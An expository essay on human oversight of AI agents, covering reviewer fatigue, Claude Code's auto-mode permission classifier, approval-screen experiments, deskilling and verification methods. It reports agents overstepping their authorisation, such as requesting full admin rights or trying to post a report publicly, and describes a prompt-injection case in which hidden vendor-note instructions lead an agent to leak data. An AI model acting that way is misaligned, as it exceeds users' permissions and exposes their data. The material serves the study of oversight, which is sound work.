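Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and when these alerts are frequent, doctors override most of them. Researchers can study this by using the software's logs to count how many alerts each clinician receives and accepts, without planting errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 2017 study of this kind by Ancker and colleagues and suggests using the same method to track whether people disagree with an AI agent less often as they tire.

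A doctor who overrides an alert may already know about the interaction and have a good reason to accept it, so an override is not necessarily a mistake. The logs record the decision but not whether it was right, and the same is true of records of people approving AI-generated work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for fatigue in reviews of AI-written code. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents during seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on the code fell from about 1.0 per review in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.8 in their latest tenth. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

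Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even from careful reviewers. They found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date, which seems to be evidence against the idea that better code caused the rise. But this evidence is weak, because each reviewer's experience and the date increase together. Without a measure of code quality, it's impossible to tell from the records whether reviewers missed more faults.

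Permission prompts are even more frequent than pull requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500, and argues that designers should treat the reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every prompt depletes. A system that requests approval for more actions could be less safe, because the reviewer has stopped reading the prompts by the time a dangerous action appears. The paper models this effect but does not test it on people.

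### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic has since run such a test with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or modified files. A newer setting, auto mode, gives most of these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, a fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has opened, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

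On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

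The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the reverse happened in only 6 cases.

By these counts, the testers would also have added little to the classifier. If either could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if the errors had been independent, so the commands the classifier missed were harder than average for people too.

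Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This is the clearest sign of fatigue so far in any test of people supervising an AI agent, but fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they had little reason to be tired. They may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command, or not expected a dangerous one. Some of the later decline may also be due to the rarity of a single dangerous command after 50 harmless ones.

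The comparison between early and late prompts would be more convincing if Anthropic had randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, but the company does not say whether it did. If the timing depended on how each person worked, the testers who reached 50 prompts first might have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 13.6% may also be too high or too low for ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own code, and someone whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when short of time.

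Anthropic does not give the number of harmless commands that testers rejected, so the experiment has a catch rate but no false-correction rate. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' use of Claude Code. Such a mistake usually leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier's 89% also depends on the commands in the test. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had actually gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably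 higher miss rate. After Anthropic improved the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12%.

### What users approve in practice

The same announcement reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. The experiment is much better evidence, because Anthropic knew which command testers should have rejected.

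Users' settings are more revealing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run at least some commands without asking. For 5%, the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Designers who compare auto mode with careful human review are therefore using a baseline that many users have already partly abandoned.

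*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the review process contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see the script's contents. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

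Anthropic also compared the harm done in manually approved and auto mode sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, the score for deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

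The flagged sessions are not a random sample, so we cannot tell from these percentages which mode causes more harm overall. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would give 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and those who left auto mode off may have been doing different work. The gap is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support.

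### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of permission prompts. One likely reason is that most prompts lack context. In their survey of agent systems, Wang and colleagues found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give the least.

A plan also gives the user more to disagree with. They may reject an error-free plan because they prefer a different approach or have just remembered a requirement. Users find something to change in about two plans out of five, so they have a reason to read the next one, whereas a user who has never seen a dangerous command has much less reason to read the next approval prompt.

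Part of the gap arises because a plan covers a whole piece of work, which may involve dozens of prompts. If a user independently rejects 3% of prompts, the chance of at least one rejection among 16 is about 39%, the same as for one plan. Rejections probably cluster in certain tasks, so the real chance is likely lower, but users who reject few prompts may still intervene in a fair share of tasks.

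The records therefore support asking people to review larger and more meaningful units, but they do not show that people catch more dangers that way. To test that, Anthropic would have to repeat its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. Someone might notice a plan to delete old customer records but overlook a harmful detail in the eighth of twelve steps. A plan also can't cover steps that the agent adds only after something fails. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload to a company drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site before auto mode blocked it.

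A team could have a person review the plan and a classifier check the individual commands. Better approval screens might also make prompts easier to judge.

### What the classifier leaves to people

The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for, not whether the finished work is correct. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. But it can miss a program that calculates every customer's tax wrongly, because every command in that program can be harmless.

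In the invoice software, a similar classifier might stop a payment to an unknown bank account. It would be less likely to catch the agent misreading $1,840.00 as $18,400, because in the original design the classifier doesn't receive what the agent has read and so couldn't compare the payment with the invoice. Anthropic's experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the company should keep the clerk who makes that comparison. Several of the customers Anthropic describes still have engineers review finished pull requests, even though they no longer approve each command.

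Anthropic also advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. It had already written in the earlier post that auto mode was no substitute for "careful human review" of such systems. This advice does not contradict the finding that people missed 86% of dangerous commands, because the experiment did not test careful review. An engineer who sets aside ten minutes to examine one database change is in a different position from someone answering the 51st prompt of a session.

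The classifier can also reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about five per 1,000, and nearly one in five of those would be dangerous. This would reduce both fatigue and the rare-error effect, but the person would never see the dangerous actions that the classifier missed. Auto mode involves even less human review, because the agent usually finds another approach after a block. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

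On October 22, 2026, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its findings to improve auto mode in all its products, but the published data come only from Claude Code. The 89% may not apply to the other apps, where people may send messages or edit shared documents and a harmful action can look quite different from a dangerous command.

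### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents suffer from both fatigue and loss of skill, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than users can read, so users approve them by habit. Over months, users also get less practice in the work itself and in questioning the evidence for a decision. A clerk can recover from fatigue with rest, but one who has not entered an invoice by hand for two years may have forgotten how to spot a wrong one. Beginners may never acquire the skills that a reviewer needs. The argument extends Bainbridge's from industrial plants to AI agents.

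Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as evidence that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals could teach agents to write confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review even harder. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not measure it in any deployed system. Developers could avoid much of this risk by not treating an approval as proof that the work was correct.

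Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't necessarily adapt to overseeing agents as they learned to judge search results, because a person evaluates a search result before using it, whereas someone overseeing an agent has to follow a series of actions as they happen. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but this does not show that reviewers catch fewer errors after months of use.

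Research on colonoscopy comes closer to measuring a loss of skill. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

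Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

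The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors inspected the bowel. If they hurried because they had more patients, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing skill.

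The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the earlier period, though the difference could be chance. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that adenomas had become rarer among the patients or that doctors were searching less thoroughly even with help.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

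| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group's performance afterward differed significantly from its performance before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a relative loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss remains possible. The two studies also measured different things. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

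Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be a temporary habit of relying on AI, which disappears once doctors stop using it. This would fit both studies, because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

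Like Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly practise the underlying task. But the Polish doctors performed nearly half of their later examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas. If the AI caused that decline, alternating between assisted and unassisted work did not prevent it. A company that has its clerks enter some invoices by hand should therefore also check their accuracy.

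## Experiments on features that make checking easier

Rest and practice can help a clerk keep spotting wrong invoices, but the clerk also needs a screen that shows what is wrong with them. Designers can change what the screen contains, what it highlights and what the reviewer must do before approving. These changes can raise the catch rate, but they can also raise the false-correction rate or take more of the reviewer's time, so a test that measures only the catch rate may make a change look better than it is.

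### Showing what an action will do

A permission prompt usually describes only the agent's next step, but the reason to refuse may come from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to match supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

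Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens:

- The plain prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The second screen adds its exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third adds the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent has done, in time order.
- The fourth contains the same facts as the third but links them to the effect of the action.

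In the invoice example, the linked screen quotes the user's restriction at the top and shows the file's history beside the transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It highlights the two log entries that support this statement, and the reviewer can open them. It does not label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the transfer's effect with the restriction.

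Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

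Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the linked screen than with the plain prompt. Almost three quarters of that drop came from giving people more information, without reorganising it.

Linking the facts may have helped, but the evidence is less certain. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the linked screen. After adjustment, the approval rate was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked screen, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People decided about five seconds faster with the linked screen than with the log, but still took twice as long as with the plain prompt.

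Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates in the table, people with the plain prompt would approve five or six of the harmful requests and reject about 80 harmless ones. With the linked screen, they would approve two or three harmful requests and reject about 140 harmless ones. At the median pace, reviewing all the requests would take over nine hours instead of four and a half. The extra time and mistaken rejections may be worth accepting to prevent three leaks of customer data but not three misnamed folders, so a designer might reserve the linked screen for actions that send data or money outside the company.

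The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because participants knew their job was to review requests and half of the requests were harmful. Even with the plain prompt, they refused 45% of the harmful requests, whereas the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The linked screen also did not help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress the chain too much, and that a diagram of how one file led to the next might work better.

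Every statement on the linked screen was correct in this experiment. In real use, software would have to work out each action's effect, and in a separate test the researchers' monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations. The researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers notice when a statement on the screen is wrong. The program can also block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, blocking reduced unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs that contained an attack, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest letting the program block clear violations and send people the cases where it lacks the evidence to decide.

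### Explanations and records of the agent's work

In many early experiments, explanations did not reduce reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people had little reason to use the explanations. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, a person may as well do the task or accept the answer unchecked.

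One experiment used mazes to test whether people accept fewer wrong AI answers when the answers are easier to check. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Solving a maze of that size takes much longer than checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall.

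Further experiments in the series supported the same account. People accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check and when they earned more money for a right answer. The payment result also fits the suspicion that Beck's bonus was too small to matter.

In the invoice software, the equivalent of the drawn route is a box around the total on the scanned invoice. The clerk sees at once that the invoice shows $1,840.00 and the draft shows $18,400. A paragraph about why the AI chose that figure would take longer to read, and the clerk would still have to find the total on the invoice.

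Explanations can also lead people to ignore what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people judged a series of candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the later rounds, they had a piece of information about each candidate that the AI lacked, and the experimenters told them so. Seeing the AI's reasoning increased their trust in it and made them rely less on this extra information. Similarly, a clerk who knows that a delivery arrived half empty could approve the full bill after reading a convincing explanation of why the figures match.

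For an agent, the usual explanation is a trace, a record of the steps it took and its reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser. In the first study, 12 people worked with the agent on tasks such as calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended in a wrong answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

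The researchers then tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan to look up ticket prices without revealing that the agent read the price for the wrong age group. The tasks were not evenly balanced across the summaries, so differences between tasks may explain some of the gap.

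The final design combined the list with links to the relevant steps, screenshots and websites. Another 12 people used both this version and the ordinary trace. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new version and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. When they found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the ordinary trace, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new version and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

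The extra confidence may be due to the ticks on the list coming from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the screen still showed a green tick. The statements in Hossain's experiment came from a record of what the agent had done. An invoice screen should likewise show the total from the scan beside the AI's figure, because a tick that means "the AI has checked this" adds no independent evidence.

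### Smaller changes and highlighted passages

Karpathy's advice to keep AI work in small pieces assumes that people review small pieces better. Before AI wrote much code, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. They asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 changed lines in a simple arcade game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other reorganised existing code. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The researchers had planted three defects.

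Splitting the changes did not help people find the defects. The 14 reviewers with a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42, and the 14 with separate ones found 17. But those with a single pull request reported six problems that did not exist, compared with one in the other group (p = 0.03). Reviews took about 14 minutes in one group and 13 in the other.

Splitting work may therefore reduce false corrections more than it raises the catch rate. That would still be valuable with an accurate AI, because its correct outputs far outnumber its errors. However, the totals are small, and 100 lines is already short. An AI-written change of 1,000 lines might gain more from splitting, but this experiment provides little evidence on that.

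Highlighting directs the reviewer to the doubtful parts of an output without splitting it up. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 people read AI-written answers about the internal affairs of a fictional company, then answered multiple-choice questions on the same matters. They could open the company's documents to check. OpenAI's GPT-5 had written the answers and marked the sentences that the documents seemed to contradict or not support.

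| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with written explanations | 86.9% |

Each kind of highlighting clearly improved accuracy, but the differences among the three kinds were too small to establish which was best. Participants ranked the displays with more information as more useful, even though the explanations brought no measurable gain. With explanations, they opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 answers, down from 12 with the two colours alone. The evidence for that drop is weak, but some people may have read the explanation instead of the source.

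These highlights were unusually reliable. GPT-5 had marked all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. The main experiment therefore could not show what happens when the software misses an error and the reviewer assumes the sentence is sound because it isn't highlighted.

In a follow-up with the same participants, Kamei and colleagues deliberately gave 10 of 20 answers the wrong highlights. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right for those answers, close to the accuracy without any highlighting, and 90.0% for the others. The wrong highlights may not account for the whole gap, because the two sets contained different questions and everyone did this part last.

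Highlighting may work partly by slowing people down. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), an experiment on AI-written code suggestions, cites an earlier study of handwriting recognition in which marking errors slowed users and led them to miss fewer. The 2023 paper's title is also a warning to designers against relying only on the probability the model assigned to each word, which is the easiest basis for highlights.

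*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Meta that directs reviewers of AI-written code in two ways. The first is a score for drift, the gap between what a developer wanted and what the agent produced. One AI infers the developer's aims from the conversation with the agent and related documents. Another describes the finished code without seeing that conversation. A third compares the two descriptions and gives a score from 0 to 100. This can expose working code that does something nobody asked for, which a reviewer who reads only the code is unlikely to notice.

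Among developers revising a change with noticeable drift, those who could see the score lowered it by 5.8 points more than those who could not. This is weak evidence that the score helps. Developers saw it only if they had chosen to use a new interface, and those who chose it may already have been more careful. The result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.026) but not in a second test (p = 0.063). The comparison also used the score itself to measure success, so it doesn't show that the code had fewer faults.

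The second feature lists the few regions of a change that most need attention. It was tested on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a problem. At least one of its first five findings pointed to the right place in about 10% of them, compared with 3% for Meta's previous AI reviewer. A person who read only the listed regions would therefore miss that place in about nine of ten such changes.

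Meta nevertheless uses these signals to reduce human review. If drift is low and the system lists no regions, authors can confirm that a change is correct and merge it without a colleague approving it first. Developers later reversed 0.33% of these self-reviewed changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes, though Maddila and colleagues had traced no defects to the self-reviewed ones. Only 78 authors a week were completing the process, so the higher rate may reflect just a few reversals.

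### Judging first and giving reasons

Software that uses cognitive forcing might ask for the person's own answer first, wait before showing the AI's answer, or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced the acceptance of wrong AI answers more than explanations did. They mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that, in the same results, the designs also made people less willing to follow correct answers, and participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

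Later results have been mixed. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no better at rejecting its wrong answers. Recording an answer takes little effort and changing it takes none, so doctors who start to doubt their own answer can switch to the AI's.

Requiring people to give a reason when they decide worked better in a randomized experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). University students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and an AI suggested eight revisions to each. Four of the suggestions were deliberately bad, including one that cited a theory and references that did not exist. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to explain why in writing.

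Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for those who did not. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones, 86% against 81%, which suggests that they judged the suggestions better and were not just more suspicious.

This seems to conflict with Beck's experiment, in which people who had to type a correct figure caught fewer errors. The results probably differ because Beck's participants had to do extra work only if they rejected a figure, which made accepting easier, while Tao's students had to write a reason either way. A designer who wants to add effort should probably require it whether users accept or reject the output.

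The reasons were often superficial, and some showed that students lacked the knowledge to judge a suggestion. Each student made only eight decisions, but a clerk who has to justify 150 approvals a day would soon paste "matches invoice" into every box. The software could require a reason only for large payments and new suppliers, or require a specific fact, such as who confirmed the delivery.

People may also need help judging an agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans with drafts based on them. Some plans had a wrong, missing or irrelevant step. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was given no questions.

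The abstract recommends the questions about assumptions because the group that received them accepted faulty work least often. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, its advantage was significant only over the group with the "what if" questions. None of the three kinds of questioning significantly reduced the acceptance of faulty work compared with no questions at all. In a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics, the questions about assumptions were even associated with less accurate feedback. The experiment gives designers no good reason to add either kind of question to a plan.

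In a stricter method, a person judges each case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this method in *Beyond AI advice* by combining answers that people had already given in ten datasets, which covered skin cancer, fake videos, hotel reviews and other subjects.

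The method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. When the AI was right, the method was 10.4 points more accurate because it used the AI's correct answers more often. When the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The method may be a poor fit for a team whose main worry is a rare, serious AI error, since it lowered the share of AI errors that people corrected.

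It also needs more labour. The first person has no draft to work from, and the share of cases that a second person had to decide ranged from 22% in one set to 49% in another.

Invoices may suit the method better than yes-or-no questions. Two parties who both get a yes-or-no question wrong will give the same answer, but two independent misreadings of $1,840.00 will usually produce different figures, which software can detect. If the AI gets 2% of totals wrong and a clerk entering them by hand gets 4% wrong, the two would disagree on about 6% of invoices, and a second clerk would need to check only those. Agreement would still prove little if both entered the after-tax total because neither had been told that the ledger needs the pre-tax amount.

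### Planted errors

To make rare targets appear more often, airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or a knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. If the screener misses the inserted weapon, the machine reveals it and records the miss. The technique also gives screeners feedback and gives the airport an estimate of their catch rate.

A company could likewise add wrong drafts to the clerk's queue. The closest evidence comes from Wolfe's simulated baggage screening, where bursts of frequent targets increased both detection and false alarms. Participants searched images rather than reviewing an AI's work, so the size of any gain for a clerk is unknown.

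If the AI gets 2% of 1,000 invoices wrong, the company would have to add about 89 wrong drafts to make errors 10% of the queue. Checking these would take the clerk about three hours at two minutes each. If the clerk caught 60% of them, the company would know the catch rate for such errors to within about 10 percentage points.

False corrections could easily cancel the benefit of planting errors. If the planted errors made the clerk more suspicious and raised the false-correction rate from 2% to 3%, the clerk would spoil about 10 more correct drafts per 1,000. Those 1,000 drafts contain only 20 real errors, and 90% of the ones caught are repaired, so the catch rate would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points to make up for the spoiled drafts. Planting errors therefore makes more sense where a missed error does far more harm than a false correction, as in airport security.

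Planting a few errors to measure the catch rate is easier to justify. Anthropic did this with the dangerous commands in its experiment, none of which could run. An invoice system would need a similar safeguard so that a planted draft never becomes a payment, even if the clerk approves it. The planted errors should copy mistakes an audit has found in the AI's real work.

### Tests and proofs

A person does not have to read everything an AI produces if a machine can check some of it. An automatic test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for the invoice program might give it an invoice for $1,840.00 and fail if the draft shows any other amount. The reviewer can then spend less time on the code and more time checking whether the tests cover the important cases.

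A passed test can also give false reassurance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defects and remained confident that the code was right.

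Many had done some checking, but used general tests that could not have exposed the defect. For example, running an invoice program on another ordinary invoice will not reveal that it mishandles credit notes. The reviewer has to think of testing a credit note, or the software has to suggest unusual cases to try. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

A formal proof covers every case its statement describes, including those nobody thought to test. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so people can rely on even a long proof without reading it.

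People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that all points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the formal version of this statement, but a mathematician has to confirm that the formal version means the same thing. That includes reading the definitions it uses, which can differ from the familiar ones. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing a number by zero gives zero.

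The reviewer also has to look at what the proof assumes. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and an unfamiliar one might assume what the proof was supposed to show. Finally, the checking program itself could have a bug. Running separately written checkers reduces that risk, because they would all have to accept the same invalid proof.

In ordinary software, the specification, a precise account of what the program must do, corresponds to the theorem's statement. A company might prove that its payment program never pays the same supplier twice for the same invoice number. If the supplier sent the bill again with "-A" after the number, the program would pay it a second time, and the proof would still be valid. The fault would lie in the specification, which someone had read and approved. A proof about the program also cannot establish that the goods arrived.

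A specification is usually much shorter than the code, but its errors may be harder to see. Beck's participants caught most typing errors but missed most errors of definition, which are the kind that someone reading a specification has to find. Proofs and tests can therefore remove much of the routine checking and still leave people with the part they do worst. But the reviewer can spend the time saved on a page of rules instead of thousands of lines of code, and can ask a colleague who knows the business to read that page too.

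### Editing, staging and undo

Some features make it easier to act on a doubt or recover from a mistake. Editing in place lets the clerk click on $18,400 and type the right amount without leaving the draft. This helps because people reject fewer wrong figures when correcting them takes work. Easy editing also makes slips easier, so the software should keep the AI's value visible beside the new one and check the invoice again after each change.

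The Kyoto trial showed that doctors could improve AI drafts by editing them. It had no group that could only accept or reject a draft, so it doesn't show how much the ability to edit contributed.

Staging holds approved work where it has no outside effect yet. Approved payments might wait in a batch until five o'clock, and an agent's changes to a database might go into a copy first. This delays the work, but it lets a clerk review the combined result and notice, for example, that the batch pays one supplier twice. The software must release exactly what the person approved, so Hossain and colleagues' design checks an action again if its details change after the review.

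Undo reverses an action after it has taken effect. It works well for a database field if the software has kept the old value, but badly for an email that someone has already read. For payments, holding the money before release is more dependable than trying to get it back.

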